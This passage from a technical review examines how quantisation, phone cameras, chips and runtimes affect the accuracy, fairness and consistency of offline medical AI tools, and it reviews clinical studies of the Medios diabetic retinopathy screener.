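|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | DeiT-Tiny | 53.0 (47.0) | 53.0 (47.0) | 45.5 (40.2) | 12.1 → 10.6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | TinyViT | 56.3 (50.0) | 55.5 (49.5) | 3.0 (2.0) | 12.6 → 1.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | ResNet18 | 50.6 (44.1) | 50.5 (44.0) | 23.4 (19.0) | 12.9 → 8.9 |
| ISIC 2019 | DeiT-Tiny | 81.3 (81.0) | 81.3 (81.0) | 81.4 (79.1) | 0.8 → 5.7 |
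| ISIC 2019 | TinyViT | 84.8 (82.9) | 84.6 (82.5) | 53.3 (47.6) | 4.4 → 9.1 |
| ISIC 2019 | ResNet50 | 76.8 (75.8) | 76.4 (75.9) | 57.8 (51.9) | 2.7 → 13.9 |

At 8 bits, accuracy for the worst-served group changed by no more than half a point. At 4 bits, the accuracy of several networks collapsed, which any developer would notice. DeiT-Tiny on ISIC 2019 is more worrying because its average accuracy rose slightly while the gap between groups defined by sex, not skin colour, grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this. Woergaard and Selvan don't say which group lost accuracy, and it could be the patients whose sex wasn't recorded.

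The accuracy gap between skin-type groups can also shrink because a model has got worse. TinyViT's gap on Fitzpatrick17k fell from 12.6 to 1.9 points because the 4-bit version was wrong about nearly everyone. The accuracy for the worst-served group is a safer measure. Even before quantisation, all three FP32 networks were about 12 points less accurate for one skin-type group than for another, and 8-bit weights didn't change that.

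Woergaard and Selvan's own method recovered much of the loss. A ResNet18 averaging about 4 bits per weight reached 45.3% on Fitzpatrick17k, and 41.5% for the worst-served group, against 23.4% and 19.0% for plain 4-bit weights. Part of that gain probably comes from fine-tuning the network for ten more rounds than the plain 4-bit version, which had no extra training. On ISIC 2019, a ResNet50 averaging 4.4 bits scored 84.9%, well above the 76.8% of the FP32 network it started from. Rounding can't produce an eight-point gain, and Woergaard and Selvan credit the additional training. The method also needs a group label for every training image, and they acknowledge that such labels can be noisy or missing.

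Rounding to 8 bits did almost no harm in Woergaard and Selvan's skin study, but two networks in Kotla and Gomez's mammogram study lost more than six points. Much of this difference may be because the skin study rounded only the weights and left the activations in floating point, whereas the mammogram study rounded both. Rounding the activations, as a phone's NPU usually requires, adds the risk of clipping. But the two studies also used different images, networks and software, so confirming this explanation would take an experiment that changed one thing at a time. Until somebody runs one, the reassuring 8-bit results for skin don't cover a full-integer model on an NPU.

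### Scores, uncertainty and rare diseases

Quantisation can change a patient's score without changing the diagnosis the app gives. The change still matters if the app displays the score as a percentage or sends patients with middling scores to a doctor for review. Both uses depend on probability calibration, meaning how closely the scores match how often patients have the disease.

Kumar, Baruah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation*, measured this for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion pixel by pixel. They argue that earlier studies of quantised segmentation models looked mainly at the accuracy of the outline and at size, memory and speed. They added two measures. Expected calibration error is the average difference between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Uncertainty agreement compares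 maps of where the original and quantised models are least sure, and a value of 1 means that both rank the pixels in the same order. The outline itself gets a Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the expert's outline and 0 for none. These are the results for a segmentation model built on ResNet50:

| Images | Version | Dice score | Expected calibration error | Uncertainty agreement |
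|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | FP32 | 0.886 | 0.103 | 1 |
| Prostate MRI | INT8 | 0.886 | 0.103 | 0.94 |
| Prostate MRI | INT4 | 0.881 | 0.114 | 0.32 |
| Lung CT, COVID-19 | FP32 | 0.785 | 0.206 | 1 |
| Lung CT, COVID-19 | INT8 | 0.785 | 0.206 | 0.93 |
| Lung CT, COVID-19 | INT4 | 0.651 | 0.365 | 0.12 |

Conversion to INT8 barely changed the outline or the probability calibration. On the lung scans, the FP32 model's confidence was already about 21 points away from its accuracy, and the INT8 version had the same error. A developer who wants trustworthy percentages has to correct the FP32 model first and then check that the correction still holds after conversion.

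Kumar and colleagues emphasise the INT4 prostate model, whose outlines were nearly as good as the original's but whose uncertainty map bore little relation to the original's. It is less clear whether this would harm a patient. They also measured how well each map identifies the pixels that the model got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The original scored 0.588 and the INT4 version 0.585, so the map was hardly better than guessing to begin with and little was lost when it changed. On 3D abdominal scans, INT4 lowered the score from a useful 0.872 to 0.860. On 3D brain-tumour scans, it lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.847, and the outline score also fell, from 0.733 to 0.646. The uncertainty map can therefore change even when the outlines don't, but their evidence that INT4 makes errors much harder to spot is thin.

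Kumar and colleagues address this by lowering the precision of one layer at a time and keeping each change only if the whole model still passes checks of its outlines, probability calibration, uncertainty and error ranking. This made the prostate model's weights 7.29 times smaller and kept the uncertainty agreement at 0.97. The search took about 41 minutes on a powerful GPU and needs images that experts have outlined.

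Choosing the precisions on prostate MRI images for models that read lung CT also kept the Dice scores close to the original, which is mildly reassuring when the calibration images don't match the patients. The 4-bit and 2-bit layers saved only storage, because the runtime used could not speed them up.

Sensitivity to a rare disease can fall a long way without any of the usual averages showing it. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, 20 of them with the disease. The FP32 model flags 18 of the 20 and raises 100 false alarms. Suppose quantisation nudges its outputs slightly towards "healthy", as happened with Wide ResNet-50 on the mammograms:

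| | FP32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases flagged | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Healthy cases flagged | 100 of 980 | 80 of 980 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 91.4% |

Accuracy can improve while the tool misses three times as many patients. The studies above offer little evidence on how often this happens. Kanneti and Shah report results for every class, but their smallest class is the healthy one, with 79 images. Woergaard and Selvan tested on 114 skin conditions but report accuracy by patient group, not by condition. Kotla and Gomez's F1 scores come closest to measuring it, and they include the worst results.

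### Large image-and-text models on phones

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of possible answers, so comparing two versions is straightforward. Large models that take a picture and a question and write a reply are harder to compare. They build the reply from short pieces of text, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 262,000 in Google's MedGemma 1.5. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next, so a rounding error that changes an early choice can change the rest of the reply. Someone then has to judge whether the new reply still means the same thing.

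MedGemma is Google's family of open models for medical text and images. In *MedGemma*, the developer documentation for the first versions, Google describes their image interpretation as strong for their size but not yet clinical-grade, and tells developers to validate whatever they build. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced the second generation, for use on servers or offline devices, in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December 2026.

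At 16-bit precision the smaller MedGemma 2 model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have. According to Ainaptic's *Google MedGemma 2 brings tool use to health AI apps* (2026), the phone version mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers and needs 4 to 5 gigabytes. Google kept higher precision for the layers that affect accuracy most.

Google has published accuracy figures for the small model but not for the compressed version that a phone would run. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small model scored 82.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 69.1% for the previous generation. Faisal's *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that Google lists the compressed version's speed on three phones, between 17 and 22 pieces of text per second, but no accuracy scores for it. MedQA consists of written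 questions, so the published score doesn't measure accuracy on images. That matters for projects like the one at AIIMS New Delhi, a large public hospital that, according to Faisal, is adapting MedGemma for skin screening.

One outside test covers the previous generation, MedGemma 1.5. A volunteer converted the model for phones, with 4-bit weights for the part that writes text and 8-bit weights for the part that processes images, and published it as litert-community's *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT*. The converted model and the 16-bit original each got 29 of 50 clinical knowledge questions right. With only 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of 5 points.

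The two versions also differed in at least one reply, since the scoring program found no clear answer in 5 of the converted model's replies and 4 of the original's. The only test of the image part was to describe a single picture, which the model did correctly. The volunteer calls this a smoke test, warns that 4-bit weights can affect both factual recall and probability calibration, and recommends the text-only version, which can't read images, for phones with little memory.

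Health workers have already used a quantised MedGemma offline. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes EaseHealth, an app by Crane AI Labs that gives advice based on Uganda's clinical guidelines. Crane AI Labs fine-tuned the model with quantisation-aware training. The app runs on Samsung A16 phones with 8 gigabytes of memory and takes about 40 seconds to answer. In a five-day trial at 15 health facilities, 268 health workers agreed to take part and recorded at least 87 assessments offline.

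The trial tested whether the app was feasible to use, and a study of its clinical accuracy is still to come. Google reports that better prompts and safety filters cut the model's fabricated statements by 62%, but doesn't compare the quantised model with the original. The app attaches a confidence score to every assessment, but Google doesn't report whether advice with high scores was correct more often than advice with low scores. Google's one clinical example is a difficult delivery in which the app flagged a risk of eclampsia, a dangerous complication that causes seizures. The midwife checked, ruled it out and delivered the baby safely. Most of the health workers' own phones had too little memory to run the app, so Crane AI Labs is looking at ways to compress the model further.

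## Does the same model give the same answer on every phone?

Two health workers with different phones can photograph the same lesion, run the same app and get opposite answers. This can happen because two cameras rarely produce the same pixels, or because the phones' chips and software calculate slightly differently. Researchers can isolate the effect of the pictures by photographing one subject with several phones and running all the images through the model on one computer. To isolate the effect of the chips and software, they can give every phone the same image file.

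### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, made the first systematic measurement of how a model's answers vary between phones, using pictures of everyday objects. They mounted an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and three cheaper Android phones in front of a computer screen, behind light-blocking curtains, and used each phone to photograph on-screen images of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. The same MobileNetV2, with fixed weights, classified all the photos.

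The model's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on all five phones, but for 14% to 17% of the images, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage "instability". A developer who compared only the five accuracy figures would miss these disagreements.

Instability can be high even when phones are about equally accurate. For example, if two phones each give the right answer for 90 of 100 patients, instability is zero when they are wrong about the same ten patients, but 20% when they have no errors in common. In the second case, one patient in five gets an answer that depends on which phone the clinic used. The difference in accuracy sets only a lower limit on instability. Accuracy was 64% on the best phone and 59% on the worst, so instability had to be at least 5%, and it was about three times that.

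Adding a phone to the comparison can also raise instability but never lower it, so 15% across five phones isn't directly comparable with 7% across two. When a classifier has many categories, phones can give different wrong answers for the same image, and instability doesn't count those disagreements if every phone is wrong. In a yes/no test for a disease, two different answers can't both be wrong, so every disagreement counts.

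The same model can give different answers even on one phone. Cidon and colleagues took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart with a Galaxy S10, without touching the phone in between. The model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". But its labels differed much less often between repeat pictures from the same phone than between pictures from different phones.

In most of the unstable cases, the model had low confidence in both its right and its wrong answers, so these were the same kind of near-ties that flip after quantisation. But for a noticeable group of images, the model had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. A developer who looks for risky cases only among low scores on a single phone would miss some of these.

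### Which step changes the picture

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. To test image processing, they took raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung, the only two of the five phones that could save them, and processed the files on a computer. To test the processor and operating system, they had five other phones classify the same stored images.

| What they varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
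|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing | ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | Five phones | Not reported | 0.64% |

These percentages come from separate experiments and overlap, so they can't be added up. Photoshop and the program ImageMagick stand in for two phones' image signal processors, because researchers can't get full access to the processor in any phone. The 14.11% therefore measures how much image processing can matter, but two real phones could differ by more or less.

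The JPEG result is a warning for any app that accepts pictures from the phone's gallery, as Okita and colleagues' leishmaniasis app does. Cutting the quality from 100 to 50 shrank the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes, and accuracy rose by half a point. Such pictures look almost identical to the naked eye, but for 7.6% of them the model was right at one quality setting and wrong at another.

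The 0.64% instability came mainly from how the phones decoded JPEG files, not from their processors. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave the same answers as each other but different ones from the Samsung, Google and Sony phones. Cidon and colleagues found that the two groups decoded the same JPEG files into slightly different pixels. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which every phone decodes identically, the instability disappeared.

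A phone can also store a picture sideways. Many phones save the pixels in whatever direction the sensor read them and add a note on how to turn the image. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes a neural network that estimated the cloudiness of water from Samsung photographs. Its preprocessing code ignored the note. This didn't matter for the Samsung pictures, which were all stored the same way, but pictures from a Huawei phone reached the network a quarter-turn off. Rotating them cut the average error from 6.98 to 6.46 units, so most of the error on the Huawei pictures had other causes. The effect might be larger for retinal photographs, because the optic disc and main vessels would be in places where they rarely appeared in the training images.

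### Retraining a model to tolerate different phones

Cidon and colleagues' main remedy is a form of fine-tuning called stability training. The program shows the network two versions of each training picture and penalises it for treating them differently:

total error = classification error + α × difference between the two versions

The classification error is the usual one. The difference is between the lists of numbers that the network produces for the two versions just before its last layer, and the developer chooses its weight, α. The researchers trained on Samsung photographs, tried several sources for the second version, and tested the trained networks on Samsung and iPhone photographs.

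| Second version of each training picture | Instability between the two phones |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% |
| Same picture with random speckle | 5.12% |
| Same picture with random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality | 5.12% |
| One of ten iPhone pictures from the same category | 4.22% |
| iPhone picture of the same scene | 3.91% |

The paper's main claim is that fine-tuning cut instability by about 75%. Since the final figure was 3.91%, that implies instability started at about 16%, which matches the original model's instability across all five phones. On that basis, ordinary fine-tuning on phone pictures produced most of the improvement, and stability training cut instability from 7.22% to 3.91%, a reduction of 46%. Both reductions are useful, but the 75% seems to come from comparing instability across five phones with instability across two.

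Random colour and brightness changes are the most practical option, because a developer can't collect pictures from thousands of phone models that change every year. With another measure of the difference between the two versions, these changes reduced instability to 4.52% without any iPhone pictures. The test covered only the Samsung and the iPhone, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to other phones.

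Cidon and colleagues also tried two approaches that don't change the model. Converting raw files the same way for both phones gave a relative reduction in instability of only 11.5%. Counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%, but that can't help a test with only two possible answers.

### Medical pictures from different phones

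The best medical counterpart is a study of skin cancer in four British hospitals. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, photographed suspicious skin lesions with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, each with the same magnifying lens attached. One central copy of the classifier, DERM, analysed all the pictures after the study had finished, so any difference between phones came from the pictures. The study therefore didn't test offline inference. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM.

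DERM performed similarly on all three phones by the usual measure, AUROC, which was between 85% and 89% for squamous cell carcinoma and between 87% and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. But DERM gave the same lesion the same label on both iPhones only 72.9% of the time. Its labels on the Samsung matched those on the iPhone 6S for 60.3% of lesions and those on the iPhone 11 for 61.7%.

Much of this disagreement may be less alarming than it sounds. DERM chooses among several labels, including three kinds of cancer, and a lesion whose label changes from one cancer to another would still need a doctor. DERM's method of picking a label also magnifies small differences. Each condition has its own threshold, and DERM reports the most serious condition whose score exceeds its threshold, so a small change in a borderline melanoma score can change the label from "melanoma" to something harmless.

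The errors that affect referrals varied less, but they did vary:

| | iPhone 6S | iPhone 11 | Samsung S10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged as melanoma | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Other lesions wrongly flagged as melanoma | 30.4% | 26.4% | 34.5% |
| Squamous cell carcinomas flagged as that or melanoma | 95.4% | 93.2% | 90.9% |

There were only 16 melanomas, so 93.3% sensitivity with the iPhone 11 means that DERM missed one. The false alarm rates are firmer evidence because they are based on more than 550 lesions. DERM raised about eight more false melanoma alarms per 100 lesions with the Samsung than with the iPhone 11. For atypical moles, sensitivity was 86.4% with the iPhone 6S and 38.1% with the Samsung, though there were only about 20 of them.

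Marsden and colleagues measured agreement between different phones, not between repeat pictures from one phone, so some of the disagreement is probably the shot-to-shot variation that changed a label from water bottle to bubble. That variation can't explain all of it, because the two iPhones agreed with each other clearly more often than either agreed with the Samsung. Nearly all the patients had light skin, so the study doesn't show whether phones disagree more on dark skin.

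A classifier can stay accurate across phones when the images are simple. *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* describes an app that reads rapid tests. The researchers photographed the same strips from three brands of COVID-19 test with several phones and found no systematic difference in accuracy between the phones. A rapid test is easier to read from a photo than a mole, since the app only has to find coloured lines at known places on a pale strip. But the researchers compared average accuracy, which also looked steady in Cidon and colleagues' experiment, so the phones could still have given different answers for individual strips.

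Smaller comparisons often can't show whether a model's accuracy depends on the phone. *An artificial intelligence-enabled smartphone app for real-time pressure injury assessment* describes tests of a bedsore-grading app on three Android phones under two levels of indoor light, using ten printed pictures taped to a forearm. It reports accuracy between 80% and 90% depending on phone and lighting, a difference of one picture, and concludes that the app was reasonably robust.

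Classifiers also make fine distinctions less accurately from phone pictures than from pictures taken with better cameras. *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* describes a model that grades facial features such as pores and pigmentation. The model gave exactly the right grade for forehead pigmentation on 58.7% of pictures from a digital SLR camera, 55.2% from a tablet and 50.5% from a phone. It was usually within one grade on all three devices. The lower accuracy would matter most for a disease in which one grade decides whether a patient needs treatment.

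A model's performance can differ even between specialist cameras. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) compares a retinal model's performance on pictures from two makes of clinic camera. The size of the difference depended on the disease, and changing the final classifier didn't remove it. The pictures also differed in quality, so the camera may be only part of the reason. If a phone app looks for several eye diseases, testing it on one wouldn't show that it is reliable for the others.

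#### Automatic enhancement

Newer phones process pictures with neural networks, which can sharpen edges and fill in detail that the sensor barely recorded. *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test of software for spotting AI-generated images, notes that real phone photographs now share some of the visual traces that image generators leave. This processing is also a risk for medical classifiers. If the phone's network was trained on holiday photos, it could smooth away the fine dots or lines that mark a disease, or add texture that the skin doesn't have.

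How often this happens is unknown, because none of the medical comparisons above tested a phone with its enhancement on and off while keeping everything else fixed. Large photo collections don't provide this evidence either, since hardly any of the million pictures in *LAION-Mobile* come from phones released since 2021, which process photos most heavily.

### The same file on different chips

A floating-point number keeps a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. One chip may add four numbers at a time and another eight, so they group the additions differently and can get different totals.

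Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured the effect by running a small network on 1,000 everyday pictures. They used four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. The boards use three ARM processor designs, and nearly all phones also use processors designed by ARM.

With one standard backend, the FP32 outputs were identical to the last bit on all four boards. On one of the boards, switching the backend to XNNPACK, Google's library of fast CPU routines, changed the FP32 outputs for all 1,000 pictures but none of the labels. On average, the outputs from the two backends agreed on about 15 of 23 binary digits, or four to five decimal digits.

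Even if no answers change in 1,000 tests, the true rate of changes could be as high as about 0.3%, but most patients would never notice a difference between phones. A developer who compares scores between phones to look for faults would notice, because every score would differ slightly even if nothing was wrong.

The INT8 version gave identical outputs on every board with both backends. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, unless the total is too large to store. The 32-bit totals in these networks can hold the sum of 131,072 products, and MobileNetV2 never adds more than 1,280 in one sum. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra confirmed the result by running 500 pictures through INT8 versions of MobileNetV2 and a larger network on two boards that use different multiplication instructions, and every output matched byte for byte.

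Two devices can give the same answer and both be wrong. The INT8 versions of these two networks gave a different label from the FP32 versions on 8.0% and 6.8% of pictures. The labels changed on the same pictures on both boards, so the differences in this test came from quantisation, not the processor.

#### Why a laptop can differ from a phone

Most laptops and servers use x86 processors from Intel or AMD, and some of these add integers differently. One of their instructions multiplies two pairs of numbers and stores the sum of the products in 16 bits, which can hold at most 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the processor stores 32,767, which is 4,133 too low. Different versions of the software pair up different numbers, so they lose different amounts.

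Newer x86 chips avoid the loss with an instruction called VNNI, which adds directly into 32 bits. ARM processors don't clip in this way. So a developer who tests an INT8 model on an older office computer may get different answers there than on the phone, which does the sum correctly.

#### When INT8 answers do change between chips

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Shin ran one INT8 ResNet-50 file, with the same scales, on several processors and counted how many of 1,000 everyday pictures got the same label.

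| Processors compared | Same integer code? | Same label, FP32 | Same label, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A78AE and Cortex-A76 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARM Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| ARM Cortex-A53 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| ARM Cortex-A76 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |
| Nvidia GPU and ARM Cortex-A78AE | No | 1,000 | 961 |

The labels from the 32-bit floating-point (FP32) model never changed between processors. The labels from the 8-bit integer (INT8) model were identical when two processors ran the same integer code, but differed on about 4% of pictures when they didn't. Overall accuracy stayed the same because about as many labels changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

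The clipping on x86 might explain the rows with an Intel chip, but not why two ARM processors disagreed on 35 pictures. Shin points to the rounding back to INT8 after the addition, a step programmers have written in different ways. Similarly, *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression for Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, reports that the calculation can use different precision or rounding rules on each. A difference of one INT8 step is also far larger than a difference in the fifth digit of a floating-point number, so it's more likely to change a label.

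Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also compared a Cortex-A53 with a Cortex-A76, and the outputs matched exactly. Both studies used the program ONNX Runtime for this comparison, so the processors alone can't explain the conflict. The timings suggest that the results conflict because Shin's two chips ran different code. In Shin's test, INT8 made the network 1.83 times faster on the A76 but 1.65 times slower on the A53. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's test of the small network, INT8 gave a similar speed-up on every board, as one would expect if they all ran the same code. Their later tests with different instructions stayed within XNNPACK, which presumably rounds the same way on both boards.

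If that is right, the runtime matters more than the chip's name. A developer who ships the same XNNPACK code to every phone and keeps the model on the CPU can expect matching INT8 outputs. Matching outputs are less likely where each phone picks its own code path. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that, for text classifiers on one GPU and one server processor, changing the device altered far fewer predictions than 8-bit quantisation did, so the effect of the device may often be small. Neither Shin nor Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran their models on phones or used medical images.

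### NPUs and silent fallbacks

NPUs are harder to predict than CPUs because their makers supply their own conversion software. Shin put an INT8 model with ready-made scales on an NPU from Qualcomm, the company behind the Snapdragon chips in many Android phones. The software ignored the scales, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The model compiled and ran without an error message, so only the wrong answers would have alerted the developer. An NPU from another company, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer than running it incorrectly.

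Both NPUs worked properly when Shin used the makers' quantisation tools. But those tools produce a model with different quantisation scales from the one the developer tested on the CPU. On the DEEPX chip, this model gave the same label as the CPU version on 939 of 1,000 pictures. So an app that uses each phone's NPU may ship several different models under one name.

The opposite fault is an accelerated backend that never runs. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra set ONNX Runtime to use XNNPACK on one board. The software gave no error and listed XNNPACK as available, but every run used the ordinary CPU code. They noticed because they had recorded the backend for each run, and they dropped those results. A developer who trusted the list would report results for two backends after testing the CPU code twice. On a phone, a silent fallback would also give the health worker answers from a combination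 of model and backend that nobody had checked.

Some fallbacks to the CPU cause a measurable delay. Gherasim and García Sánchez (2025), in *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models*, timed networks on a Samsung Galaxy Tab S9, an Android tablet with a Snapdragon chip. An INT8 version of ResNet18, a small image classifier, took 0.61 milliseconds on the NPU. The dynamic-range version took 37 milliseconds because the NPU can't convert between number types during a calculation, so it keeps passing work to the CPU and back. The FP32 version took 79 milliseconds on a single CPU core.

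### What conversion costs on one tablet

Gherasim and García Sánchez also measured accuracy on each of the tablet's processors, again with everyday pictures. These are their results for ResNet18:

| Version | CPU | GPU | NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 68.81% | 68.81% | 68.82% |
| Dynamic-range | 68.71% | 68.71% | 68.71% |
| INT8, with floating-point input and output | 65.87% | 65.87% | 65.96% |
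| INT8 throughout, including input and output | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

Within each row, the choice of processor changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Individual labels may still have changed, as 4% did in Shin's test despite steady accuracy, but Gherasim and García Sánchez don't count those changes. They had to use an older version of LiteRT for the NPU because the newer one didn't work properly with it, so an app that supported all three processors at the time would have needed two runtimes.

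The version in the last row does no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. It failed in the same way on every processor, so the hardware didn't cause the failure. The calculations inside the network probably didn't either, because the version in the row above also uses INT8 for them. The two versions differ in their input and output. When a model expects INT8 pictures, the app has to convert the pixels using the model's own scale and zero point, and a mistake there would give the network meaningless input. Gherasim and García Sánchez don't identify the cause. They dropped this version from their other tests, which is reasonable in a speed comparison. Such a failure would be dangerous in a clinic, but testing a few labelled pictures on any one phone would reveal it.

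Converting the networks from PyTorch, the software they were trained in, to LiteRT lowered their accuracy by 0.83 to 1.77 percentage points before any quantisation. For four of the five ResNets, this loss was larger than the further loss from INT8 quantisation. ResNet50 lost 1.77 points in conversion and 0.41 points in quantisation. Gherasim and García Sánchez attribute the conversion loss to differences in how the two programs carry out the same operations.

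Part of the loss may come from differences in how the images were resized or cropped. Adding the losses back gives original accuracies of 69.76% for ResNet18 and 80.86% for ResNet50, the same figures that PyTorch publishes. If the researchers used the published figures instead of testing the original models on the same prepared images, the loss would include any effect of those differences. Either cause makes a patient's result less accurate, but a preprocessing mismatch is a bug in the app that a developer can fix.

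### The claim about Snapdragon chips

A much-repeated claim from 2026 is that one INT8 model scored 93% on one Snapdragon chip and 71% on another. *Same INT8 Model Shows 93% to 71% Accuracy Variance Across Snapdragon Chipsets*, a short web post, has that range in its headline, but its text gives the best result as 91.8%, on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. The post cites the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA as its source and does not describe the model, test data or method. The claim does not appear to come from a documented study.

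A gap that size is possible, since Shin saw accuracy collapse when a Qualcomm NPU ignored a model's scales. But the post also lists limited memory bandwidth as a likely cause, and slow memory delays an answer without changing it. Without knowing the model, the runtime and the backend, nobody can tell whether the older chips calculated differently, whether the software quantised the model again for each chip, or whether someone made a mistake in the test. The 71% and 91.8% figures are therefore no basis for rejecting or approving a phone.

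## How accurate are offline phone tools in real clinics?

A clinical study measures the combined effect of the camera, the operator, the released model and the patients. When the tool gets a case wrong, the researchers often can't tell which of these caused the error, but the overall error rate is still the figure a health service needs.

Of the offline phone tools, Medios AI has the longest record in clinics. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease often causes no symptoms until sight is at risk, so people with diabetes need regular checks. Doctors grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and "referable" disease usually means moderate or worse. Some researchers also count macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, as referable.

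Medios runs on the phone inside the Remidio Fundus on Phone, a handheld retinal camera. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sosale, Aravind and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version, which ran on an iPhone 6. A small network checks the quality of each picture and prompts the operator to retake poor ones. Two larger networks then test for disease, one using the original picture and the other a copy with enhanced contrast, and a simple formula combines their scores. Medios classifies a patient as positive if any picture is positive.

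Sosale and colleagues say that the software is as accurate on a phone as on a server because the algorithm is the same, but they report no test of this. The claim needs testing, because Gherasim and García Sánchez's networks lost up to 1.8 points of accuracy in conversion alone.

### Five studies of referable disease

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2019) reports the first evidence, from Mumbai's public dispensaries in August and September 2018. A health worker with minimal training photographed patients with diabetes after drops had widened their pupils. Of 255 patients, 231 agreed to take part, and most of the others didn't want to wait or have blurred vision from the drops. The researchers left out 18 patients whose pictures an ophthalmologist judged unreadable. For the other 213, they compared the software's answers with the grades a retinal surgeon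 and a trainee gave the same pictures, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

Sensitivity was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 78.2% to 100%. That interval corresponds to detecting 15 of 15 cases, so the result is based on about 15 people.

*Use of offline artificial intelligence in a smartphone-based fundus camera* (Jain, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger study by the same group. Health workers with two weeks' training photographed 1,378 patients at 47 dispensaries, and the software flagged all 68 people with referable disease. This is much firmer evidence than the first study provided. The enrolment period includes the two months of the first study, so some patients may be in both.

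Sosale and colleagues tested the software at a specialist diabetes hospital in Bangalore. A trained technician photographed undilated eyes, and five retina specialists graded the pictures. The specialists' majority diagnosis was the reference standard for judging the software's accuracy.

*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) studied a mobile clinic that already screened people with diabetes in rural Dominica. The clinic's grader, who has a British qualification in retinal screening, took the pictures and decided whom to refer. The researchers ran the software only after the study ended, so that it couldn't influence the grader.

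The newest of the five, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), tested version 3.0 of the software, which Medios released in November 2024, in a general outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia. Optometrists took the pictures without widening the patients' pupils. Two optometrists also graded the pictures, and a retina specialist settled disagreements.

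| Place and year of screening | Analysed | With referable disease | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, 2018 | 213 of 231 | About 15 | 100% (78–100%) | 88% | About 39% |
| Mumbai, 2018–19 | 1,294 of 1,378 | 68 | 100% (95–100%) | 89% | 33% |
| Bangalore, 2018 | 900 of 922 | About 201 | 93% (89–96%) | 93% | 78% |
| Dominica, 2021 | 535 of 587 | 215 | 81% (76–86%) | 92% | 87% |
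| Liberia, 2025 | 1,198 of 1,589 adults | 11 | 91% (59–100%) | 99.7% | 71% |

Two of these rows differ slightly from the published results. Jain and colleagues report a specificity of 89.55%, but their results table adds up to 1,370 patients, apparently because it counts 81 false alarms twice. Removing the duplicates gives 88.9%. Sosale and colleagues report an interval of 91.3% to 94.7% for sensitivity. An interval that narrow would fit a sample of 900 people with the disease, but they had about 201, so the table shows a wider one.

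### Why the results differ

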